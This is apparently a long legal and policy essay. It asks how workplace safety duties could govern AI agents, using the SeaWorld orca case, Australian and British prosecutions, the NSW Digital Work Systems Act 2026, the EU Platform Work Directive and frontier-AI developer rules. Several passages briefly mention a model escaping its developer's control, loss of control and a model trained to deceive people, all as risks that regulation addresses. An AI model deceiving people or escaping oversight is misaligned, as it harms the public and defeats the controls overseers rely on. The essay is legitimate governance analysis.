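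SeaWorld argued that its training made killer whales safe enough to work with. It rewarded whales with food for the behaviour it wanted, and taught trainers to spot "precursors", the signs that a whale might become aggressive. It also wrote detailed reports when something went wrong. A developer might defend an AI agent in much the same way, by arguing that it has trained the agent with rewards, has people watching for warning signs, and learns from each incident.

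But SeaWorld's own reports showed the limits of these methods. On several occasions whales had given no immediate warning or had ignored the emergency signals meant to stop them. In 2006 a whale pulled a trainer underwater by the foot and submerged him repeatedly for about ten minutes. A whale that SeaWorld owned and had trained killed a trainer in Spain in 2009, and Tilikum had killed one in Canada in 1991. The administrative judge thought SeaWorld was holding its trainers to a "near-impossible standard" by expecting them to foresee every attack, and that managers then criticised their decisions with hindsight.

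SeaWorld had to change how people worked near Tilikum, but it did not have to make him predictable, and the department did not have to explain why he attacked. The D.C. Circuit found this change feasible mainly because SeaWorld had already made much of it. After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld kept trainers away from Tilikum and stopped all deep-water performances with its whales. Tilikum could still perform almost all the same behaviours from behind a barrier, and SeaWorld never argued that the change would hurt its profits.

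It also did not matter that the trainers had accepted the risk. Congress placed the duty on employers, and employees' consent does not reduce it. Likewise, the company still owes that duty to a picker who knows that the agent sets a punishing rate and takes the shift anyway.

### The dissent

Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the US Supreme Court in 2018, dissented. He argued that the Department of Labor had no authority to decide whether the whale shows were too dangerous, and he did not decide that question himself.

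Kavanaugh relied mainly on *Pelron*, a 1986 decision about a chemical manufacturer. In that case, the commission that reviews safety citations held that the department could not treat the normal activities of a dangerous industry as a "recognized hazard", because an employer can never remove risks inherent in its business. Kavanaugh thought close contact with whales was as normal at SeaWorld as tackling is in American football. A builder can make construction safer and still deliver the same building, but in a show "the product is the production", so changing how the work is done changes the product.

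He also considered it irrational for the department to regulate SeaWorld while saying it had no power to ban tackling or set a speed limit for motor racing. He did not believe that Congress in 1970 had silently given officials the power to remake sports and entertainment.

The majority answered that *Pelron* excludes only hazards that an employer cannot prevent. SeaWorld controlled who went near its whales, and barriers did not force the park to close. SeaWorld had not raised the comparison with football before the commission, and the court saw no need to decide a hypothetical case about another industry. Administrative Law Matters (2014), a legal blog, found the dissent entertaining but not compelling.

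The majority has the better argument on these facts, since SeaWorld's own changes showed that it could run the shows without close contact. Kavanaugh's question about who should decide is harder to dismiss. The majority deferred to the department's reasonable reading of the law, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes for themselves. An American court might now be more open to the argument that Congress never meant a safety agency to redesign a business.

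An AI supplier might argue that an agent that must wait for a manager's approval is no longer the product it sells, just as SeaWorld argued that contact was part of a trainer's job. Under the majority's approach, a court would look at what the business had already done. If the warehouse lets managers approve rosters in quiet months and removes that check only before Christmas, it will have trouble claiming that full autonomy is essential.

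### Is an AI agent like a killer whale?

The analogy is good in one important respect. Like SeaWorld with its whales, a company can train and watch an AI agent but cannot be sure what it will do next. The sensible response in both cases is to limit the harm an unexpected action can do. In the warehouse, that could mean keeping pickers out of an aisle during restocking, or setting a maximum rate that the agent cannot change.

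But the American duty covers only recognised hazards, so it may give little protection to the first people an AI agent hurts. Everybody at SeaWorld knew that killer whales were dangerous, whereas an agent's particular hazard may be new. In the warehouse, the company's own injury figures might have been enough to make the hazard a recognised one by the end of August.

Much depends on how generally a court describes the hazard. SeaWorld argued that every whale behaves differently, and a software supplier could say the same about every version of its model. The court still accepted a hazard common to all the park's killer whales, partly because a substantial share of them had been involved in incidents. But *Pelron* suggests that "the possibility that an AI agent will do something unexpected" would be too broad, because nobody could eliminate it without getting rid of the agent. A prosecutor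 would do better to name something the company can prevent, such as software raising the pace of work without limit while trolleys block the aisles. Hurrying through blocked aisles is a familiar danger, even if software is a new reason for the hurry.

More troublingly, the court counted SeaWorld's precautions against it, treating its special rules for the orca Tilikum and its incident reports as evidence that the company recognised the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to write less down about its AI agent. British law gives less reason to do that, because an employer can break the law by failing to think about a danger, and good records may be its best evidence that it did enough.

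Whales are also easier to separate from workers with a physical barrier than the warehouse agent, which affects people through the schedule and pace of their work. SeaWorld cited an earlier decision, *American Cyanamid*, in which the same court had held that the general duty clause does not apply to an employer's policy "as contrasted with a physical condition of the workplace". A company might call its picking rate a policy. But the policy in *American Cyanamid* barred women of childbearing age from jobs with high lead exposure unless they had been sterilised, and the court had found that it did not affect employees while they worked, whereas a picking rate affects them all day.

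The clause covers only hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and this limit may be a greater obstacle. A whale that can drown people meets that threshold, but a company could dispute whether work that causes a sore back does. The general duties in Britain and Australia have no such threshold.

### Are these duties too vague to be fair?

A fair criminal law should let people know in advance what they must do. A general duty gives little guidance, especially for AI, where there is little established practice. After an injury, an inspector can nearly always think of something the company might have done differently. If the company also carries the burden of proof, it may seem to face punishment for failing to foresee what became clear only after the injury.

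The Australian case of *Kirk* shows that the danger is real. Kirk was a director of a company that owned a farm near Picton, in New South Wales. Mondaq's *OHS prosecutions an allegation of failure to ensure safety is not enough* notes that he had no farming experience and was in poor health, so he left the farm to its manager, Mr Palmer. According to the High Court of Australia (2010), Palmer left a road that led to his destination and drove an all-terrain vehicle down a steep slope. It overturned and killed him. Nobody found out why he left the road. The state's Industrial Court convicted Kirk and the company and fined them $121,000.

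The High Court overturned the convictions. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission* (2010) points out that the charges had not identified the acts or omissions that made up the offences. Kirk and his company could not show that a precaution was unreasonable when the prosecutor had not said what it was. The prosecution had also called Kirk as its own witness, which the rules of evidence did not allow.

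After *Kirk*, a prosecutor in New South Wales had to identify the breach. Under the law at that time, the employer still had to show why compliance was not reasonably practicable, according to Mondaq's *Kirk decision gives clarity to employers responsibilities under NSW OHS law*. Mondaq's *Industrial Court of Queensland finds against High Court's Kirk decision* reports that the Queensland court did not follow the ruling because it considered its own state's legislation too different.

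*Kirk* and *Chargot* are hard to reconcile, since both involved a fatal vehicle accident that nobody could fully explain. British courts answer the vagueness objection by requiring that defendants have fair notice of the case against them. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a note from a London solicitors' association, calls this the overriding test. In *Chargot*, it was enough for the prosecution to allege risks from driving or using dumper trucks. British judges also think it fair for employers to carry the burden of proof. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal reasoned that employers have chosen to run a business in a regulated field and are in charge of the activity.

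The Australian rule is fairer to the defendant, and it needn't make AI cases impossible. A prosecutor could charge the company with failing to try the June version on one shift before using it throughout the warehouse, or with failing to cap the picking rate when deliveries arrived. Neither charge would require the prosecutor to explain how that version works internally. The manager could answer either one with evidence about cost and what people knew at the time.

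American courts keep the duty from being too vague by limiting it to preventable hazards, or to measures that a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known were required. SeaWorld argued that it had no fair notice, and pointed out that California's inspectors had not cited its San Diego park after a whale dragged a trainer underwater and broke a bone in his foot. But the inspectors had warned in their 2007 report that only ending work in the water with the whales could guarantee safety. The D.C. Circuit held that SeaWorld could have anticipated that it would have to use precautions it had already adopted after other incidents.

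In *Commission v United Kingdom*, the European Commission made the opposite challenge. It argued that the British duty was too lenient because the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers avoid responsibility that the EU's workplace safety directive placed on them. The EU's highest court rejected the challenge in 2007. Casemine summarises the ruling as meaning that Article 5 of the directive does not require absolute employer liability, but the court decided only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. Absolute liability would have made it clear to employers that they were liable for every injury, but not how to prevent injuries.

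None of these replies removes the problem entirely. When a hazard is unfamiliar, the American approach best protects employers from surprise, but it leaves the first people to get hurt less protected. British law requires employers to look for dangers nobody has pointed out, and a small business may misjudge what that involves. Improvement notices can reduce the unfairness, since a manager who has received one about the picking rate can hardly complain later that the duty was too vague.

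## AI under workplace safety law

Legislators can make a general safety duty less vague by stating what it covers. New South Wales did this for AI in its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026, but the main parts had not taken effect by June. Britain's regulator and Australia's national safety body think existing duties cover AI at work. The EU has written separate rules for platforms such as delivery apps, and member states had to put those rules into national law by 2 December 2026.

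### What counts as a digital work system?

The New South Wales Act defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* records that the 2025 version of the bill also listed software. According to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, an article by the law firm Mallesons, parliament dropped the word to address concerns that the definition could capture email and other messaging systems.

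Dropping it probably achieved little. An algorithm is a set of steps for turning an input into a result, so a spam filter and a spreadsheet that sorts pickers by surname both contain one. Employers reasonably complain that the definition covers almost everything on an office computer.

The Act's definition of a digital work system is broad enough to include software that sorts people by surname, but using such a system isn't an offence. The main duties apply where a system puts workers' health or safety at risk, which sorting by surname rarely does. A narrower definition would also be easy to avoid. If the Act covered only software that learns, the supplier of a warehouse AI agent could replace the learned model with a fixed formula that set the same picking rate and tired the pickers just as much.

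### The two new duties

The first new duty adds to the general duty in section 19. It requires a business (the PCBU) to take reasonably practicable steps to stop its use of digital work systems from putting workers' health and safety at risk. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) inserts it straight after the paragraph that requires safe systems of work.

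The second is a new section, 21A, about allocating work. Its first subsection repeats the duty for risks from "the allocation of work by a digital work system". The second subsection requires the business to consider whether allocating work "by or using" such a system creates any of four risks, all of which could arise in the warehouse.

| Risk the business must consider | What it could look like in the warehouse |
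|---|---|
| Excessive or unreasonable workloads | The picking rate climbs because only fast pickers are on shift |
| Excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance | The agent compares someone in their first week with the fastest crew |
| Excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance | The agent uses scanner data to time every trip to the toilet |
| Unlawful discriminatory practices or decisions | A pregnant picker slows down and stops getting shifts |

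The two duties would cover different parts of what went wrong in June. The picking rate and the preference for fast pickers fall under section 21A. The large afternoon deliveries probably don't, because ordering stock isn't allocating work, even though it determines how crowded the aisles will be. The addition to section 19 covers them because it applies to any use of the agent. That makes it broader than the EU's AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses would leave out a system sold only for ordering stock.

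The words "by or using" also cover an agent that only makes recommendations. A manager who approves the agent's roster every Friday is still using it to allocate work, so the company has to consider the four risks.

Discrimination is an odd subject for a safety law. The subsection doesn't require any effect on health, although losing shifts can damage a worker's mental health. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026), which summarises a national consultation, reports a more general concern that people treat safety law as the solution to problems with only a tenuous link to work or worker safety. The overlap with other laws is fairly mild here. They already prohibit the discrimination, and section 21A requires the company to look for it before anyone complains.

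The duty to "consider" workloads gives an inspector something definite to ask about, although the verb is weak and a careless company might spend only five minutes on it. If the warehouse manager has no record of considering workloads before the June update, the inspector can pursue that without understanding the model. If the manager did consider them and found a danger, the other duties require the company to do what is reasonably practicable about it.

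The Act doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable". In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, written for the employers' group Business NSW, Greenwood (2026) says official guidelines will have to define them. But the guidelines the Act requires are about union inspections, so they may not do so. Mallesons suggests that employers start from the existing codes of practice on fatigue and psychosocial hazards (features of work that can harm mental health). Those codes will help employers assess a 14-hour roster, but will be less help in deciding how many items an hour is too many in a crowded aisle.

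A business can't avoid these duties by buying its software. The law firm Holding Redlich advises that the PCBU is responsible for the safety risks even when an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. The Act creates no matching duty for the algorithm's developer.

### Union officials and the agent's records

The strongest criticism of the Act concerns a new power for union officials. The state's Industrial Relations Commission gives some officials permits to enter workplaces and investigate suspected breaches of safety law. SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, explains in *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that permit holders could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. The Act also lets them require the business to give "reasonable assistance" with access and inspection.

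The assistance matters because an official can see that a conveyor belt is missing a guard, but learns nothing from looking at the agent's login screen. With help, the official could get three months of picking rates and find out which settings a supervisor can change. This could also make it easier to act before anyone gets hurt. In the national consultation, one regulator thought that prosecuting businesses for risks that had not yet harmed anyone deterred others, but said the evidence was hard to gather.

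Under the Act, the official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow SafeWork NSW's guidelines. The business may refuse if helping would break a state or federal law. According to Mallesons, the maximum fine for refusing without such a reason is A$66,770 for a company and A$13,310 for an individual. Either side can call in an inspector or take a dispute to the Commission.

Employers fear that officials will see much more than they came to inspect. Greenwood gives the example of a building firm that runs its whole business through one portal. An official checking how the firm allocates work might also learn that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, or what margin the firm makes on wages. Both could be very useful to a union in a pay dispute. The law firm Lander & Rogers adds that officials may need little to "suspect" a breach, and that these systems may contain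 information that employers have a legal duty to protect.

The legal exception deals with that last point, at least where a statute protects the information. The notice period is also less restrictive than it sounds, since permit holders can normally enter without notice to investigate a reasonably suspected breach. But the exception leaves a gap for commercial secrets, because a confidentiality clause in the warehouse's contract with its supplier probably wouldn't count as a law that excuses the company from helping.

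The guidelines could solve most of this by letting a business supply an extract from its system. An official concerned about the pace of work needs the picking rates, the rosters and the rules that connect them, but not the payroll. If the guidelines let officials search a live system freely, Greenwood's objection will be much harder to answer.

### What has taken effect

The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* lists only three items that started then, all related to preparing the guidelines. In June, SafeWork NSW had not yet issued the guidelines. It planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft.

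SafeWork NSW says that everything else, including the two new duties, will start on a date the government announces, at least a month after the guidelines appear. On that timetable, the duties can't begin until about two months after the public first sees a draft. Holding Redlich instead reads the Act as requiring only the inspection power to wait for the guidelines, so the government could start the duties sooner. Mallesons' account is closer to the regulator's, but the government chooses the date on either reading.

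Because of the delay, the Act's duties could be repealed before any court has interpreted them. Mallesons reports that the state's conservative Coalition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election, due in March 2027.

If they survive, enforcement will probably begin gently. Holding Redlich expects education at first, along with improvement notices that require an organisation to assess its systems and control the risks. SafeWork NSW has committed to engaging about 20 specialist inspectors for psychosocial hazards, a small team for a state with hundreds of thousands of businesses. Their work will include digital systems.

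### Did existing duties already cover AI?

The state's treasurer told parliament that the bill would "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers algorithms and online platforms. Many commentators replied that this was not in doubt. According to Mallesons, they think the general duty in section 19 was already broad enough to cover any new technology.

HSE takes the same view of Britain's goal-setting 1974 Act, and it also expects employers to control risks from cyberattacks. On this view, a hack of the warehouse agent that doubled the picking rate would be a safety problem as well as a security problem.

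Safe Work Australia reached a similar conclusion in guidance released on 23 July 2026, which says the process for managing these risks "remains the same as for any workplace hazard". The guidance is most useful for its examples, several of which involve technology that does what its buyer wanted. Automating routine tasks can leave people with only the demanding ones, while the business decides it needs fewer staff. If a robot took over all the light boxes in the warehouse, the remaining pickers would lift heavy ones all day. Safe Work Australia's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) also describes a filter meant to stop abusive messages that blocks harmless ones too, adding to workers' frustration and workload.

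Safe Work Australia's recommended controls include designing automated work so that people can change the pace, switch tasks or pause for a break. A business might also choose rostering software that warns when shifts are likely to cause fatigue, though it shouldn't rely only on a mathematical model to judge how tired people are. The business must consult workers before introducing technology that may affect their health and safety. A health and safety representative who reasonably believes that an update has created a new risk can request a review of the controls if the business hasn't already reviewed them properly.

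The commentators are probably right about the law. It is hard to think of a danger from the warehouse agent that the general duty would miss, and that duty is already in force in New South Wales, while the specific duties are still waiting for a start date. But a manager can easily believe that choosing scheduling software is a matter for the IT department, and a general duty does little to correct that. The new Act makes it explicit that the choice is a safety matter and lists four things to check. It also provides for help with inspection, which the general duty does not. Guidance from Safe Work Australia could correct the misunderstanding faster and in more detail, but the agency isn't a regulator, and ignoring its advice doesn't in itself break the law.

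### One country, several laws

Australia's states and territories agreed to base their safety laws on one model, so that a company with warehouses in several states would face roughly the same duties in each. New South Wales has now departed from that model. Business NSW argued in *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) that the state "should not charge ahead of the rest of the country".

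Thomsons' *AI at work* reports that Victoria, which never adopted the model law, proposed workplace surveillance laws in July 2026 that would tighten controls on biometric monitoring, emotion recognition, covert surveillance and automated decisions that affect workers' rights. A company with warehouses in Sydney and Melbourne could soon have to follow two sets of rules for the same AI agent.

Safe Work Australia was already reviewing the model laws. It published a discussion paper in September 2025, then received 118 written responses and held more than 100 meetings. Nearly everyone supported common laws, and many were frustrated that states kept amending their own versions. Opinion on the New South Wales proposal was mixed. Some regulators pointed out that national decisions take so long that states act alone when a new risk appears.

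That explanation weakens the complaint about New South Wales. A state that waits for national agreement leaves its workers without specific protection in the meantime, and in 2025 nobody could say how long that would be. The Act also allows for a national solution, because the minister must review it if the model laws come to cover substantially the same subject. For a company with sites in both states, the extra cost should be moderate, because it can assess its agent once against the strictest rules and will mainly have to deal with different arrangements for unions and regulators. Many participants in the consultation were at least as worried that inspectors enforce the same law differently between states.

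The final report came out on 19 October 2026. According to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), it calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies to address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. Loss of control is not among the four risks in section 21A. This omission is unfortunate because a fast picking rate is much less dangerous if a tired picker can slow down for ten minutes.

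A strategy doesn't bind employers. To turn it into law, governments would have to agree on a text for the model Act, and each parliament would then have to pass it. The warehouse supplier could easily release 24 more versions of its agent before that happens.

### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more specific than the British or Australian general duties, but it applies to far fewer businesses. It covers digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps, which use automated systems to organise work that people do for customers. Using an AI agent to set shifts does not by itself make the warehouse company a platform.

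A delivery app might allow a courier 14 minutes for a trip that takes 17 at the speed limit. Article 12 of the Directive requires the platform to evaluate the risks that its automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks. It must then assess whether its safeguards suit the conditions in which people work and introduce measures to protect them. The platform could base its delivery times on real traffic and stop penalising couriers who arrive late.

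The same article prohibits a platform from using automated systems in any way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their health. This prohibition has no exception for precautions that would cost too much, so it is stricter than section 21A in New South Wales. Courts will still have to decide how much pressure is undue.

Platforms must also evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. A human must make any decision to suspend or close somebody's account. Two years is a long time for software that changes every month, so the continuing duty to assess safety risks is more important than the scheduled evaluation.

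The Directive addresses the lack of expertise differently from New South Wales. Workers' representatives may choose an expert if they need help understanding a platform's proposals, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. An expert may be more useful than a company's help with logging in, since someone still has to interpret the records.

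The safety provisions in Article 12 of the Directive protect only platform workers who have an employment relationship, so they exclude couriers who are genuinely self-employed. The Directive makes employment easier to establish by presuming it when the facts show that the platform controls and directs the work, but the platform can rebut the presumption. Australia's general duty also covers contractors, so a court can consider whether the delivery times were safe without first settling the courier's employment status.

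The deadline for national laws passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how well the Directive works. As with product liability, a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company.

### After the design is finished

Legal scholars have argued for years that work safety law should play a larger part in governing algorithmic management, the use of software for managerial tasks such as assigning work and judging performance. In *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers* (2023), Aude Cefaliello, Phoebe Moore and Robert Donoghue argue that "safety by design" covers only one phase of a technology's life.

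The warehouse example shows why the later phases matter. After the supplier finished designing the agent, the company bought it and asked it to favour fast pickers. Supervisors then learned whether anyone would back them if they overruled it, and the supplier kept sending updates. At each stage, people could have made the work safer or more dangerous. The pickers might have warned about the aisles, but their first real chance to do so came after the agent arrived. Employers must assess risks and consult workers throughout these stages, whereas a designer does most of its work before they begin.

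The argument needs some qualification as a criticism of current product law, which already covers more than a system's original design. The AI Act requires a provider to manage risks throughout a system's life, and the EU's new liability rules hold makers responsible for updates. But the provider is still managing the risks of a system that 400 customers use in different ways, and it will have no part in the decision when one of them cuts the afternoon shift from 20 people to 15.

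### Platforms as machines

In *Digital Labor Platforms as Machines of Production* (2024), Veena Dubal and Vitor Araújo Filgueiras treat platforms as machines for managing labour. In a traditional factory, a press stamped the metal while a foreman decided who worked at it and how fast. A delivery app does the foreman's job through a mechanism that people built and can change.

A regulator that treats a platform as a machine can require it to have guards, much as old factory laws required fences around moving parts. For example, a rule could make every delivery app log couriers out after ten hours. Such a rule resembles product regulation because it specifies a feature of the software and protects everyone who uses it, whatever their employment status. It also regulates the system of work, because the feature limits working hours, which are central to how work is organised.

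The contrast between the product approach and a process duty is easiest to see when one company makes a machine and another runs it, as with the warehouse and its supplier. It is less clear for a delivery platform, which usually builds its own software and uses it to direct its own couriers. A product regulator and a workplace inspector would both go to the same company and might well ask for the same change.

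A product regulator would check whether the courier app met its requirements, including the ten-hour limit. A workplace safety inspector would also check whether couriers were working safely under it. Many couriers use several apps, and someone logged out of one after ten hours may open another. Each app would then comply with the rule even though the courier was exhausted. A process duty doesn't solve this automatically, but it requires each platform to look at what its couriers are doing and to coordinate with other platforms where their work overlaps.

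The machine comparison is useful for finding better controls. Work safety law ranks engineering controls above instructions, and a cap in the software protects couriers much more reliably than a poster telling them to rest. The comparison is less useful for dangers that no single feature causes. A regulator could specify a safe delivery time, a fair bonus and a sensible map, and couriers might still take risks on a rainy night to reach the twentieth delivery, when the bonus is paid.

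### Is the software really the problem?

A human manager can do almost everything that section 21A is meant to prevent. Factory workers faced impossible targets long before computers, and a supervisor who timed workers and favoured some of them could have caused the same injuries. Mallesons reports that some critics consider the New South Wales changes well meant but "fundamentally flawed" because they treat digital systems separately. On this view, the real problem is badly designed work, and a law about algorithms may lead managers to examine the software but overlook the staffing, layout and targets they chose themselves.

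This objection fits the warehouse fairly well, since the company asked for the preference for fast pickers and owns the narrow aisles. Safe Work Australia's guidance also partly supports the critics, because many of its examples are cases of poor training, too little consultation or too few staff.

Software changes the problem, though. A harsh supervisor affects one shift, while an agent can apply the same rule to every shift at 400 sites. Pickers can argue with a supervisor and usually know when a new one has started, but they may not know that the agent changed overnight.

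Section 21A does not narrow the general duty, which still covers blocked aisles, staffing and supervisors who time workers with a stopwatch. But a busy manager may assume that the four listed risks are the only ones to manage. An inspector can guard against this by looking first at how the work is done. If pickers are hurrying through blocked aisles, the company has to deal with that, whether the hurry comes from an algorithm, a bonus or a person shouting.

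## Safety duties on AI developers as firms

A workplace inspector can make the warehouse company clear its aisles but has very little power over the company that trained the agent's model. Many suppliers build their agents on a general-purpose model from a much larger company, which may not know that the warehouse uses it. A third approach would apply the process duty from work safety law to that developer. The developer would have to run its business safely, including how it trains, tests, secures and releases models, and would owe this duty to the public as well as to its own staff.

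California, New York and the EU already have similar rules for developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Six companies made similar promises to the White House in September 2026. These rules and promises are much narrower than Britain's 1974 Act. Most concern catastrophes, and they rely heavily on precautions that developers choose for themselves.

### The case for regulating firms

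Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. They start with the difficulty of deciding which models to regulate. California's SB 1047 bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each one. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding, but it almost certainly took too few calculations to train for the bill to cover it.

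Even counting the calculations is difficult. If a training run crashes and restarts, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. A model that keeps learning from its users also never clearly finishes training. A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

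Rules about how AI is used put the burden on people who can't see inside the model. If a developer accidentally trains a model to deceive people, the developer's customers will have trouble noticing, and they may be the ones it deceives. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm helped decide who saw the advertisement.

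A firm is easier to identify than a dangerous model, and it changes more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a pill as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as firms because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Likewise, a developer can endanger the public without changing any model, for instance by letting a spy steal its training methods or quietly abolishing its safety committee.

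Regulating the firm also avoids the argument about whether an updated model is a new product. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report sooner if it made a decision that substantially added to the risk. This would apply whether the decision concerned a new model, an update or a way of connecting two old models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They don't settle what such a company should have to do. The options range from publishing information, through appointing a chief risk officer and hiring outside auditors, to constant government inspection of the kind nuclear power stations face.

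Coglianese and Crum support similar duties for many more firms. Their management-based rules would require any company that develops or uses risky AI to plan for how the AI could cause harm, and would let regulators and outside auditors review the plan. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona street in 2018. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night.

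In the warehouse case, Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would probably cover only the company that trained the underlying model. Coglianese and Crum first ask whether a human doing the same task would warrant regulation. Work safety law already applies to managers who set a dangerous pace, so under their test the warehouse company and its supplier would probably both need a plan.

### What the current rules require

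California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases its rules on both the model and the firm. Its main duties apply to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses internally. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

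The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the June update injured two extra pickers a month in each of 400 warehouses, it would injure 800 people a month without meeting this definition.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped this ban. The signed law requires faster incident reports than California's does and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027,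 although the Hoover Institution lists the Act among laws that took effect in 2026.

According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), three states had enacted laws requiring safety frameworks by August 2026. The consultancy ML Strategies describes Illinois's S.B. 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models.

Federal law could displace the state rules. The Hoover Institution notes that a presidential order in December 2025 sought to pre-empt state regulation of AI. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a plan for a federal system in June 2026, the same week as a bipartisan draft bill.

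The EU asks more of developers. Its code of practice for models with "systemic risk" dates from July 2025. The AI Act sets the threshold for these models at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's. European authorities can also designate models below the threshold case by case, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

The code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when it was published, but the Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

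The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) has no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

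The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

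| Rule | What the firm writes | What it must do | What it reports | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | A public safety framework, reviewed every year | Follow the framework and protect whistleblowers | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nobody has to, but the framework must explain how the firm uses outside assessors |
| New York: RAISE Act | A similar framework | Follow it | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California |
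| EU code, safety chapter | A framework, and a report on each model | Keep risk within limits it has set in advance | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| White House Accord | Minimum internal standards | Monitor its models and fix problems | Findings to a committee of its own board | An external auditor |

The Accord contains much of what Coglianese and Crum recommend, but it has no regulator. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, said it was only "a start". It could still be useful, because a company that has hired an auditor and set up a board committee has fewer grounds to argue that a law requiring both would be unworkable.

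### From factories to social media

Britain has already tried to adapt the duty in its 1974 Act to regulate technology companies. In work for the charity Carnegie UK Trust in 2018 and 2019, Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed that social media platforms should owe their users a general duty of care, enforced by a regulator. They compared a platform to a public place that somebody has built and runs. The owner of a theme park doesn't control everything visitors do, but does design the paths, queues and barriers. Woods and Perrin borrowed from the 1974 Act because its broad duty had remained useful through decades of change in industry.

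The government adopted the idea in 2019, and much of it survived in the Online Safety Act 2023. Platforms must assess the risks their services create, take proportionate steps to reduce them, and repeat the assessment before significantly changing the service. The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Like an employer, the company must examine its own design choices, such as what its algorithm recommends to a 13-year-old.

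Parliament replaced the single general duty with separate duties for illegal content and for the protection of children, and listed the criminal offences and types of content that matter most. In 2022 ministers dropped the planned duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics argued that platforms would respond by deleting lawful speech. Suppose an adult recovering from an eating disorder finds her feed full of legal posts that glorify starvation. Woods and Perrin's proposal would have required the platform to consider whether its design was harming her, whereas the Act mainly requires the largest platforms to offer her tools to filter such posts out.

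The codes also have a different legal effect from those in work safety law. A platform that takes the measures Ofcom recommends for a duty counts as complying with that duty, even if it knows of a danger that the code doesn't cover. This gives companies more certainty but removes much of the pressure to keep looking for new hazards, and that pressure was the main attraction of the 1974 model.

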